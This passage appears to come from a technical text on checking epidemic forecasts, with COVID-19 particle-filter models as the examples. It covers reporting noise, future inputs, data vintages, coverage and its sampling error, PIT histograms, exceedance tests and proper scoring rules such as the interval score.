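A quantity that has the same value in every particle adds nothing to the spread of the forecast, even if its true value is uncertain. In *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic*, each particle followed its own estimated trajectory of R up to 5 April 2020 and kept its last value after that. The forecast intervals therefore included uncertainty about R on 5 April, but not the possibility that R would change later.

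The assumed pace of change in R also differs greatly between systems. Plank and colleagues let R change randomly each day, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Starting from 1, R would therefore have a 95% range of about 0.82 to 1.18 after 14 days, compared with 0.28 to 3.6 under Norway's random walk.

Leaving out reporting noise makes an interval too narrow. Suppose the particles' expected admissions for day 14 average 30, with a standard deviation of 6. An interval based on these expected values alone runs from 18 to 42. If real admissions vary around their expected value with Poisson noise, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{36+30} = 8.1$ and the proper interval is 14 to 46. The narrower interval would contain the actual count about 85% of the time, or only a little more than half the time with the Saskatchewan noise setting, $r = 5$.

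The error is worse at short horizons, when the particles' predictions are still close together. If their expected admissions for tomorrow have a standard deviation of 2, an interval without Poisson noise would contain the actual count about half the time, or about a fifth of the time with $r = 5$.

The amount of noise depends on the size of the count as well as on $r$. Plank and colleagues set $r$ to 100 for both cases and admissions and describe the resulting noise as close to Poisson. This is roughly true at 50 admissions a day, where the standard deviation is 8.7, compared with 7.1 for a Poisson distribution. At 1,000 cases a day, the standard deviation is 105, more than three times the Poisson value of 32.

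### Inputs that have not happened yet

Some models use daily data as inputs, and a forecast needs values for these inputs on every future day. Norway's model uses test numbers, imported cases and travel between counties, while Saskatchewan's uses tests, imported cases, and first and second vaccine doses. When the Saskatchewan model subtracts hospital admissions from the number of tests, a forecast has to use the model's own predicted admissions, because the reported ones do not exist yet.

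Storvik and colleagues reused figures from the previous 21 days. This kept the weekly pattern, because 21 days is three weeks and so each Monday's figures were reused for a later Monday. But if the values repeat in order, day 1 of the forecast uses figures from 20 days before the origin, and day 14 uses figures from seven days before it. A 14-day forecast would then ignore the most recent week, so a jump in testing that began five days before the origin would not affect it.

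The effect of a wrong guess depends on the input. With Norway's detection formula, a forecast based on 10,000 tests a day will overpredict positive results by 39% if laboratories do only 5,000, even if its infection numbers are correct.

Imported cases can matter a lot when there are few local infections. The Norwegian model assumes an average of 2.8 undetected imported infections for each detected one, so ten more detected imported cases a day add 38 infected people a day to the model. Errors in the figures for travel between counties probably matter more for county forecasts than for national ones, because all counties share one value of R.

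Vaccination changes a 14-day forecast more slowly. If 0.5% of the population gets a first dose each day, 7% will have had one after two weeks. With the 80% efficacy that Li and colleagues assumed, this lowers the susceptible share by at most 5.6 percentage points. Agencies also know about some vaccine deliveries and appointments in advance.

Another option is to choose a target that depends less on the unknown input. Bayer and colleagues forecast the share of tests that would be positive in Orange County, because the number of cases depends on tests that have not yet taken place. If $V$ is the number of tests, $\mu$ the expected positivity and $Y$ the number of positive results, their model gives the positivity a variance of

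$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{Y}{V}\right) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{V}\left(1+\frac{V-1}{c+1}\right)$$

where a higher $c$ means less overdispersion. Suppose $\mu$ is 10% and $c$ is 200. With either 20,000 or 10,000 tests, the standard deviation of the positivity is about 2.1 percentage points, while the expected number of cases falls from 2,000 to 1,000. A rough guess at the number of tests is therefore enough to forecast positivity.

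Positivity still depends on who gets tested. If a shortage of tests leads clinics to test only people with symptoms, positivity will rise even if infections don't. The Orange County model represents this preference with a parameter that changes over time, but a sudden change in testing rules during the forecast would cause an error.

Bayer and colleagues made their forecasts retrospectively and apparently calculated positivity from the actual later test totals. This should have made little difference to their results, because the totals have so little effect on positivity. But it would make a forecast of case counts look more accurate than it would be in real use. Suppose cases are proportional to tests, the epidemic model has a typical error of 20%, and the agency's guess at future test numbers has a typical error of 30%. An interval that allows only for the model's error would contain about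 95% of the counts when checked with the true test numbers, but only about 72% in real use, where the two errors combine to 36%.

Rerunning bad forecasts with the true inputs can still help modellers find the cause. If the forecasts remain poor with the true test numbers, better guesses about testing will not fix them.

### Data vintages

Counts often change after an agency first publishes them. A data vintage is the data as they stood on a particular date. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of US data. Indicators from medical insurance claims arrived three to five days late and then changed in a fairly regular way as more claims came in. Reported cases arrived after one day, but later corrections were irregular. A spike in the case data around Charlotte, North Carolina, remained until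 a major correction on 19 October 2020, which also changed the counts for earlier days.

The most recent counts are often too low. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* compares successive versions of the data for Massachusetts and California. When cases were counted by test date, the last three days tended to be incomplete in Massachusetts and the last seven in California. Adding these case counts to a hospital forecast improved it in many weeks but made it less accurate overall than a forecast using hospital data alone.

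In this example, cases grow by 4% a day. By the evening of 10 March, the agency has received 90% of the results for 8 March, 70% for 9 March and 40% for 10 March.

| Test date | Cases known on 10 March | Cases known on 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 100 | 100 |
| 7 March | 104 | 104 |
| 8 March | 97 | 108 |
| 9 March | 79 | 112 |
| 10 March | 47 | 117 |

If growth continues, there will be about 203 cases on 24 March. A filter that treats the first column as complete will estimate that transmission has dropped sharply. Even a forecast of no change from 10 March would predict only 47 cases, less than a quarter of the 203. A filter run later on the corrected data starts from 117 cases and avoids this error.

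One remedy is to scale down each particle's expected count to allow for late reports, as Bayer and colleagues did for deaths. For 10 March, a particle with 117 expected cases then predicts 47 reported ones, which agrees with the data. Another is to ignore the last three days of data and run the model for 17 days from 7 March. This avoids having to estimate the share of cases not yet reported, but the forecast then misses any change in transmission during those three days. Plank and colleagues similarly left out the latest three weeks of data when they estimated the share of New Zealand cases who needed hospital care, because hospital records arrived late.

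### What each kind of check can prove

Modellers can compare forecasts with later data in three ways.

| Check | What it can prove | Hindsight that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts archived in real time | How accurate the agency's actual forecasts were, including the effects of late files, mistakes and manual changes | None, if nobody changed the archive |
| Reruns on archived vintages | How accurate a fixed version of the model would have been with the data available each day | The modellers may have chosen the model or its settings after seeing how the epidemic went |
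| Reruns on final data | How well the model forecasts when its past data are complete and correct | Later corrections to the data, as well as any hindsight in choosing the model |

McDonald and colleagues measured how much better forecasts appear when they are made with final data. They forecast case rates for 306 US hospital regions on every day from June to December 2020, first using only the data available on each date, then using final data. Average scores looked up to 10% better with final data. That difference is large compared with the models' advantage over a simple no-change forecast, which was about 20% at best and about 10% at the longest horizons when they used only the data available at the time.

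Two models that used insurance claims also performed almost equally well on final data, but the one whose input data had smaller revisions did better on the data available when each forecast was made. An agency comparing them only on final data would have had little reason to choose that model.

Even this careful comparison contained some hindsight. Google had not yet published its data on searches for loss of smell and taste when the test period began, and it later published them with a delay of at least a week. McDonald and colleagues used the final values as if they had been available immediately. The model with the Google data was the only one that beat the plain model on average when cases were rising, but because of the hindsight, this result doesn't prove that the data would have helped a forecaster at the time.

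Modellers can rerun old forecasts fairly only if someone has saved the data that were available at the time. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database with an "as of" feature, which returns the figures as they stood on any date. The group behind the database regularly sent forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub from July 2020. Hubs like this one and its German counterpart collect forecasts before the outcomes are known.

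An archive of real forecasts is the strongest evidence of how a system performed, but it may mix several versions of the model. If a team fixed an error halfway through, the overall score doesn't measure either version on its own. A rerun on vintages can test the new version over the whole period, but it can also hide the original problem. For example, if the Saskatchewan model were rerun with the higher Delta limit on transmission from the start, the results would not include any forecasts that the old limit had spoiled.

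The published Saskatchewan check appears to be a rerun designed to imitate daily use. To protect confidentiality, its plots of hospital admissions replace each real count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is that count. A day with two real admissions therefore has a 14% chance of being plotted as zero. As a result, readers can't use these plots to determine exactly how many real counts fell inside the forecast intervals.

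### A rolling test on deaths in England

Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020), in *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, ran a test on hospital deaths in England using the data as they stood on past dates. The health service published a daily file of newly reported deaths by date of death, so the team could compare the files to reconstruct what was known on any past date.

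The team took each day from 15 April to 4 May 2020 as the forecast origin, held back all deaths reported later, and refitted the model. Each of the 20 runs estimated the final number of deaths for recent days and forecast up to six days ahead in seven regions. They treated each day's death count as final after 14 days, by which time the data contained more than 95% of the deaths that hospitals would report within 28 days.

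The 95% intervals contained 93% to 95% of the final counts for forecasts one to six days ahead, but as few as 84% for some of the days just before the origin. The estimates for those earlier days were very accurate because most of the deaths were already in the data, but their intervals were slightly too narrow.

Reporting also became faster during the study. In several regions, the share of deaths reported within two days rose from around 50% to around 70% over two weeks. If the model had kept using 50%, it would have overestimated the number of recent deaths by about 40%. Instead, the model let the share vary over time and by day of the week.

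The test is a good example of how to imitate real use, but it provides little evidence about 14-day epidemic forecasts. The longest horizon was six days, and deaths were falling fairly steadily throughout. The model fitted a smooth curve to the trend in deaths and did not represent transmission, so the test did not involve predicting a change in R.

### Choosing exactly what to forecast

Published work uses the term "14-day forecast" in several ways. It can mean the count on day 14, the total for days 1 to 14, or the average over those days. The last two contain the same information, since the average is the total divided by 14.

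| Work | What the 14-day comparison covers |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The average over days 1 to 14, in the published plots |
| Plank and colleagues | The daily counts on days 8 to 14 |
| McDonald and colleagues | The average over days 8 to 14 |

An average is easier to predict than a single day because random variation partly cancels out and because the average includes early days, when errors in the trend have had less time to grow.

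Suppose a model expects 20 admissions a day, and its estimate of the daily growth rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The resulting trend error is about 14 × 3% = 42%, or 8.4 admissions, on day 14, and averages 7.5 × 3% = 22.5%, or 4.5 admissions, over days 1 to 14. Poisson noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 admissions for a single day and 1.2 for a 14-day average. The table combines the two errors.

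| Target | Trend error | Reporting noise | Combined | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count on day 14 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 1 to 39 |
| Average over days 1 to 14 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 11 to 29 |

The interval for the average is about half as wide, although the model and data are the same. Good results for 14-day averages therefore do not show that the model can predict the count on day 14.

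An average also removes the effect of weekends, which is one reason McDonald and colleagues used seven-day averages. A 14-day average suits an agency that orders supplies for two weeks, but it can be misleading for planning beds. If the number of patients rises by two a day from 20 to 46, the average over 14 days is 33, but a hospital with 40 beds runs out of beds on day 12.

To forecast a total, the agency has to add up the days within each particle before taking quantiles. Adding up the daily limits instead makes the interval too wide, because few particles are near the same limit every day. For example, if admissions average 20 a day with independent Poisson noise, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 29 for each day. Those limits add up to 406 over 14 days, but the upper limit for the total is only about 313. The quantiles of the total can't be calculated later from daily quantiles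 alone, so agencies should also store them or each particle's full forecast.

### Why daily forecasts overlap

A forecast made on 1 March covers 2 to 15 March, and the next day's forecast covers 3 to 16 March, so they share 13 of their 14 days. The count for 15 March appears in all 14 forecasts made from 1 to 14 March, so an unexpected outbreak on that day can make all of them look worse.

If the daily errors were independent and equally large, the errors in two 14-day averages forecast a day apart would have a correlation of 13/14, or 0.93. For forecasts a week apart, it would be 0.5. In the Saskatchewan check, daily forecasts from day 100 to the end of July 2021 give about 410 complete 14-day comparisons, but that time span contains only about 30 non-overlapping 14-day periods. The check therefore measures coverage much less precisely than 410 independent forecasts would.

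Errors in forecasts made on consecutive days can be related even when each forecast gives only the count on day 14. Forecasts made on 1 and 2 March have different targets, 15 and 16 March, but a lockdown on 5 March would probably make both too high. On New Zealand's weekly schedule, days 8 to 14 of one forecast end just before days 8 to 14 of the next begin, so each day is used only once at each horizon. But a wrong estimate of R still affects all seven of those days in a forecast together.

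Overlap also matters to the people who use the forecasts. Bayer and colleagues found that their four-week forecasts were poor when transmission changed quickly, and that some would have predicted the wrong direction of change for up to a couple of weeks. They considered this acceptable because policy makers would wait for several consistent forecasts before acting. But forecasts made a week apart use mostly the same data and similar estimates of transmission, so several can easily agree and still be wrong.

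## Coverage and how to count it

Coverage, the share of later observations inside intervals of a given level, has a simple formula. For $M$ forecasts with interval limits $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ and later observations $y_i$, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) defines it as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\,\Big|\{i : \ell_i \le y_i \le u_i\}\Big|$$

An observation equal to either limit of an interval counts as inside it. Suppose an agency's 95% intervals for admissions on four days are 12 to 35, 14 to 40, 15 to 44 and 17 to 50, and hospitals later report 25, 40, 47 and 30 admissions. Three of the four observations are inside their intervals, so coverage is 75%.

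The level of an interval is a probability within the model. However bad the model is, about 95% of the particles' simulated counts lie inside a 95% interval, because the agency chose the limits that way. Coverage is how often the real counts fall inside the intervals, so the agency can calculate it only after those counts arrive.

With small counts, even a perfect forecast can have coverage above the nominal level. If intensive-care admissions follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, the 50% interval runs from 2 to 4 and contains 62% of the counts, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 7 and contains 98.8%. No interval with whole-number limits contains exactly 50% or 95% of these counts. For small counts, an agency should compare coverage with the probability the forecast assigned to the interval.

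### Why a Bayesian should care

Observed coverage can count against a Bayesian's 95% intervals, even if the 95% is a degree of belief given the model and the data. Dawid argued this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) with the example of a weather forecaster who gives a 75% interval for each next day's maximum temperature. By the forecaster's own probabilities, every interval has a 75% chance of containing the temperature, whatever happened on earlier days. The successes should therefore behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the forecaster has to be certain that the long-run share will be 75%.

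The same holds for any subset of days, as long as the forecaster selects each day before knowing its outcome. An agency can therefore check the forecasts it made while admissions were rising, and those should also have the right coverage. It can't select the days on which admissions later jumped, because even a good forecast will do worse on those.

The argument requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast. Daily 14-day forecasts don't meet this condition, but every 14th forecast does.

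Dawid also considered a forecaster who uses a model with unknown parameters and a prior that excludes none of their possible values. If the model is correct for some set of parameter values, then under fairly weak conditions the forecaster will eventually learn those values from the data, and the forecasts will become well calibrated. Persistently bad coverage is therefore evidence against the whole model, and changing the prior won't fix the coverage.

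This creates a problem for Bayesian theory, because a forecaster who is certain of being well calibrated can't consistently learn from evidence to the contrary. Dawid concluded that forecasters should hold their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, which people change or discard when it conflicts with reality. He doubted that any prior could avoid the problem by correcting itself, and Oakes proved that none can in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985).

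In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane objected that the theorem is about infinite sequences, so no finite run of misses strictly contradicts it. He is right, so an agency has to judge how large a shortfall in coverage, over how many forecasts, is too large to be due to chance.

### Errors in both directions

If 70% of observations fall inside the 50% intervals, the intervals are too wide. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals are about one and a half times as wide as they should be.

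In *Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations in Wisconsin*, Aravamuthan, Mandujano Reyes and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in seven regions of Wisconsin during the autumn 2020 surge. They refitted their models every week to the last 28 days of data and forecast up to seven days ahead. The table shows the coverage of their intervals.

| Forecast | 20% intervals | 50% intervals | 90% intervals |
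|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 day | 30.2% | 68.3% | 96.8% |
| Cases, 3 days | 30.2% | 67.7% | 97.9% |
| Cases, 7 days | 32.4% | 70.7% | 98.6% |
| Hospital admissions, 1 day | 63.1% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
| Hospital admissions, 3 days | 57.5% | 70.2% | 84.5% |
| Hospital admissions, 7 days | 56.3% | 68.9% | 84.7% |

For seven-day case forecasts, the coverage of both the 50% and the 90% intervals is consistent with intervals about one and a half times too wide. But Aravamuthan and colleagues compared each forecast with "observed" cases that were the same model's median estimates from data available 14 days later, not reported counts. Those estimates are smoother than reported counts and share the model's assumptions, so reported cases would probably have fallen inside the intervals less often.

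They did use reported counts for hospital admissions. At seven days, the 20% intervals contained 56.3% of the counts, but the 90% intervals contained only 84.7%. The forecasts were too spread out in the middle and gave too little probability to large errors. The mix of regions may partly explain this. Most admissions were in the Southeast region, and the intervals could have been too narrow there and too wide in regions with few admissions. An agency that checked only the 50% intervals would have wrongly concluded that it could narrow all of them.

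The average coverage of global death forecasts in 2020 was closer to the stated level. Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, studied weekly forecasts for 81 countries from March to November. In the forecasts that ran for four weeks, the 50% intervals contained 56.3% of observations one week ahead and 45.6% four weeks ahead, so they were slightly too wide at one week and slightly too narrow at four.

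Bhatia and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated, but these figures are only averages. Four weeks ahead, the average error was 2.6 times the number of deaths, and it varied enormously between forecasts. They also smoothed the reported deaths with a three-day average before the comparison, which removed some of the noise and probably raised coverage. In their separate one-week forecasts, the 50% intervals contained 58.7% of observations and the 95% intervals contained 89.4%, a milder version of the Wisconsin hospital pattern.

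Coverage shows whether the stated uncertainty was about right, on average, for one target in one place over one period. The Wisconsin figures don't measure coverage for the following winter. Newer systems can also have intervals that are too wide. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the 50% intervals of 28-day forecasts contained 61% to 63% of observations, and the 95% intervals contained 98% to almost 100%.

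### The sampling error of a coverage figure

For $n$ independent forecasts with true coverage $c$, the standard error of the measured coverage is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

With 140 forecasts and $c = 0.95$, this is $\sqrt{0.0475/140} = 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. For 50% intervals it is 4.2 points.

The two levels are useful for detecting different faults. The next table shows the coverage of intervals with the wrong width, assuming normal errors, and how many standard errors that coverage is from the stated level with 140 independent forecasts.

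| Width of the intervals | Coverage at 95% | Distance from 95% | Coverage at 50% | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the right width | 81% | 7.7 SE | 35% | 3.6 SE |
| One and a half times the right width | 99.7% | 2.5 SE | 69% | 4.5 SE |

An agency should report coverage for both the 50% and 95% intervals, because the 95% intervals are better for detecting forecasts that are too narrow and the 50% intervals are better for detecting forecasts that are too wide.

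Overlapping daily forecasts of a 14-day average are not independent, and 140 days contain only about ten separate windows. If true coverage is 95%, the standard error of measured coverage with $n = 10$ is 6.9 points, almost four times what it would be with 140 independent forecasts. A well-calibrated system has a 9% chance of covering eight or fewer of ten windows. A system whose 95% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes has an 11% chance of covering all ten.

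Ten is a rough estimate of how many independent forecasts the 140 overlapping ones are equivalent to. If daily errors are independent and normal, so that overlap is the only link between forecasts, the 140 measure 95% coverage about as precisely as 22 independent forecasts would. This is more than ten because two forecasts with similar errors can still differ in whether their intervals contain the outcome. But if a wrong estimate of R throws off the forecasts for two or three windows in a row, the number could be below ten.

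The global death forecasts show how strong the dependence can be. Bhatia and colleagues report that the share of observations inside the 50% intervals for forecasts four weeks ahead had a standard deviation of 40.9 percentage points, apparently across countries and weeks. If the seven days of each week were independent, the standard deviation would be about 19 points. Seven days in one country therefore gave about as much information as one and a half independent days. Some of the variation may come from lasting differences between countries, and the three-day smoothing adds to the dependence.

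The Wisconsin result also depends on how many observations are independent. The seven-day case percentages match whole numbers out of 441, which would be nine weekly forecasts of seven days in seven regions. If all 441 region-days were independent, the standard error at 50% would be 2.4 points, and the excess coverage of 20.7 points could not be chance. If each region's week counts as one observation, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the excess is still more than three times as large. If all regions rose and fell together, there were only nine independent observations, the standard error is 16.7 points, and the excess could easily be chance. The number of independent observations is probably between these extremes, so the intervals were probably too wide, but the size of the excess is uncertain.

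### Block resampling

Block resampling estimates the standard error from the record itself, without assuming a number of independent windows:

1. Write down a 1 for each forecast whose interval contained the observation and a 0 for each miss, in date order.
2. Cut the record into blocks that are longer than the dependence is likely to last, such as 28 days.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the old one, and calculate its coverage.
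4. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the estimated standard error.

Suppose 140 forecasts include seven misses, all in the same 28-day block, so coverage is 95%. Coverage is 75% in that block and 100% in the other four, which gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. The formula for independent forecasts gives 1.8 points because it ignores the clustering. If the record covers several regions, each block should include all of them, since a national lockdown affects them at the same time.

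Resampling blocks still tends to overstate precision when the record is short. *tsbootstrap* (2026) tested 90% intervals for the mean of a simulated series of 200 values, each strongly correlated with the one before. Resampling single values gave intervals that contained the true mean 27.8% of the time, and resampling blocks raised this to roughly 70%.

Dependence that fades very slowly is worse. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) reports a simulation in which forecasts had the correct 90% coverage. Even with about a million observations, a test based on a standard block bootstrap wrongly rejected them 44% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while a related method, block sampling, did so 5.7% of the time. An agency with five or ten blocks has far less data, so even its block-based standard error is only approximate.

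### The probability integral transform

Coverage records only whether an observation fell inside an interval, while the probability integral transform, or PIT, records where it fell in the whole forecast distribution. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, the PIT value of an observation $y$ is $u = F(y)$. A value of 0.9 means the forecast gave a 90% probability to a count of $y$ or lower.

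If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An observation is inside the central 50% interval when its PIT value $u$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, so a histogram of PIT values shows the coverage at every level.

Counts need an adjustment because $F$ rises in steps. *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts* (2021) uses a random draw between the bottom and top of the step:

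$$u = F(y-1) + v\,\big[F(y) - F(y-1)\big], \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

If the forecast is Poisson with a mean of 3 and two patients arrive, $F(1) = 0.199$ and $F(2) = 0.423$, so $u$ is a random number between these two values. With 10,000 particles, the agency can replace $F(y-1)$ with the share of simulated counts below $y$ and $F(y)$ with the share at or below it.

*Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), two widely used guides, print this formula with $F(y)$ as its first term. This must be a misprint, because it can give values above 1. If $F(y-1) = 0.90$, $F(y) = 0.98$ and $v = 0.5$, the printed version gives 1.02, while the correct formula gives 0.94.

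The table shows the share of PIT values in each quarter of the range for normally distributed forecasts with different faults.

| Forecast | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Flat |
| Two thirds of the right width | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% | U |
| One and a half times the right width | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% | Hump |
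| Half a standard deviation too high | 43% | 26% | 19% | 12% | Slope |

The biased forecast in the last row would be hard to detect from coverage. Its 95% intervals contain 92% of observations and its 50% intervals contain 45%, but low PIT values are more than three times as common as high ones. A flat PIT histogram doesn't prove that forecasts are good, since periods when they are too high can cancel out periods when they are too low.

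Funk and colleagues checked the calibration of weekly forecasts from the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in the Western Area of Sierra Leone by testing whether the PIT values were uniform. They treated p-values of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration. The forecasts came from a susceptible-exposed-infectious-recovered model with changing transmission, fitted by particle MCMC. The best of 16 ways of running the model forward gave p-values of 0.26 at one week ahead, 0.14 at two weeks, 0.03 at three and below 0.01 at four. The version that the team had published during the epidemic gave p-values of 0.02 at one and two weeks, and below 0.01 after that.

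These tests used only 24 forecasts at one week ahead and 21 at four, so a p-value of 0.26 is weak evidence of good calibration. Forecasts several weeks ahead also overlap, which makes the low p-values less certain than they look. Bosse, Funk and colleagues later advised against formal tests of PIT values in most applied work because forecast errors are often correlated, and recommended looking at the histogram instead.

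### Counting exceedances

An exceedance is an observation above a given forecast quantile. If the forecasts are right, 10% of observations should exceed the 90% quantile. An agency that staffs hospital beds up to the upper limit of its 95% interval needs to count exceedances as well as coverage. If 5% of counts are above that limit and none are below the lower one, coverage is 95%, but staffed beds run out 5% of the time instead of the 2.5% the forecast implies.

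Colaneri, Damian and Frey (2022) tested exceedances 14 days ahead on Austrian COVID-19 cases in *A Filtering Approach for Statistical Inference in a Stochastic SIR Model*. They used a nested particle filter, similar to SMC², to fit a model with susceptible, infectious and removed groups and a randomly changing transmission rate. They made 20 forecasts 14 days apart, starting on 1 September 2021, so that the forecast periods did not overlap.

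| Forecast quantile | Expected exceedances | Observed exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 10 | 11 |
| 75% | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 0 |

A joint test of how many observations fell between each pair of neighbouring quantiles gave a p-value of 0.521, so the results are consistent with good calibration. But 20 forecasts are too few to assess the upper tail well. The chance that none of the 20 observations exceeds the 90% quantile is 12% for a correct model and 54% for a model whose true exceedance rate is only 3%.

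The forecasts were also wide. On 23 December 2021, shortly before the Omicron wave, the central 80% of the distribution for daily cases two weeks later ran from 494 to 16,338. Colaneri and colleagues warn that the test results vary with the chosen dates, horizon and quantiles. They also found that the forecast distribution was sensitive to the filter's settings, which took some experimentation to choose, so some hindsight may have influenced the test.

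An agency that repeats such a test every week will eventually get a low p-value by chance. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) avoids this with e-values, a method it takes from *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021). An e-value works like a bet against the forecaster that can't make money on average if the forecasts are calibrated.

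A bet against 95% intervals multiplies the stake by 3 after each miss and by 0.895 after each success. If misses happen 5% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1. For forecasts made 14 days apart, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 5%, however often the agency checks. Three misses in the first ten forecasts bring the stake to 12 times its starting value. Four bring it to 42 times, which passes the threshold of 20 and is enough to reject the forecasts.

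Daily forecasts overlap, so they need a stricter rule. The agency can split them into 14 series, each with one forecast every 14 days, run a separate bet on each series, and average the highest stake each bet has reached so far. That average has to reach about 143 instead of 20, under the rule Grob and colleagues give for such forecasts.

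## Interval width, scoring rules and baseline forecasts

Suppose half of a region's days are quiet, averaging 10 hospital admissions, and the other half fall in epidemic waves, averaging 60. Daily admissions follow a Poisson distribution with the corresponding mean. An agency that knew only this long-run pattern could issue the same 95% interval every day, from 5 to 73 admissions, and about 96% of the counts would fall inside it. Its 50% interval, from 10 to 60, would contain about 54% of them. Coverage would be close to these figures on both quiet days and wave days.

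The forecast would still be of little use, because it never shows whether to staff for 10 admissions or for 60. A forecaster who recognised the current phase could give an interval of 4 to 17 on quiet days and about 45 to 76 during a wave.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, studied this problem with a simulation. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean that changed at random from one trial to the next. An ideal forecaster knew the current mean. A long-run forecaster always issued the distribution of outcomes across all trials. A third forecaster, named after the meteorologist Hamill, picked at random from three forecasts: one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low and one 1.3 times as wide as it should be. The table gives the results of 10,000 trials.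 The last two columns are scores, defined below, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Continuous ranked probability score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Long-run | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

All three forecasters had almost flat PIT histograms, although every one of Hamill's forecasts was wrong. We can distinguish them by the width of their intervals, but not by coverage or PIT values.

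Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast distribution is. It depends on the forecast alone, so an agency can measure it before it knows any outcomes. A sharp forecast can be badly wrong, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness *subject to calibration*, which means preferring the narrowest of the forecasts that agree with the outcomes.

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so an agency applying this principle has to decide how much miscalibration to accept in exchange for narrower intervals. Gneiting and colleagues also constructed forecasts that have flat PIT histograms but a smaller total variance than the true distributions. An agency that picks the narrowest of several forecasts with flat histograms could therefore pick a wrong one. A proper scoring rule avoids both difficulties by combining calibration and sharpness in one number.

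### Why a proper score rewards honesty

A scoring rule gives a penalty $s(F, y)$ to a forecast distribution $F$ when the outcome is $y$. The rule is proper if, for outcomes that really come from a distribution $G$, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $G$ itself:

$$E_{y\sim G}\,[s(G,y)] \le E_{y\sim G}\,[s(F,y)] \quad \text{for every } F$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows the distribution $G$ expects a lower penalty from reporting $G$ than from reporting any other forecast.

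Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that an intensive care unit will fill up. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the unit fills and 0 if it doesn't. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

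Forecasters could manipulate coverage in a similar way if it were used as a score. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% by issuing 19 intervals from zero to a million and one that is certain to miss.

FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge that CDC runs each season, used an improper score until the 2018–19 season. The score gave credit for probability placed within a set distance of the outcome (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). Suppose a forecaster thinks levels 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and the rule accepts a miss by one level. Putting all the probability on level 2 earns a perfect score at any of those levels, while the honest forecast loses points if the outcome is 1 or 3.

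### The interval score

For a central interval from $\ell$ to $u$ with stated coverage $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha(F,y) = (u-\ell) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(\ell-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<\ell) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u)$$

where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width of the interval, and the other two penalise counts below and above it. For a 95% interval $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each admission outside the interval costs 40 points.

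Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% interval of 40 to 160 admissions and another gives 80 to 120. If hospitals admit 110 people, both intervals contain the count, and their interval scores are their widths, 120 and 40. If hospitals admit 130, the wide interval still scores 120, but the narrow one scores 440, which is its width of 40 plus a penalty of 40 for each of the 10 admissions above its upper limit.

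The factor of 40 makes the score proper. Raising the upper limit by one admission adds one point every day and removes 40 points from the penalty on days when the count lies above the interval. This improves the expected score only if the chance of such a count is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that a 95% interval should leave at each end.

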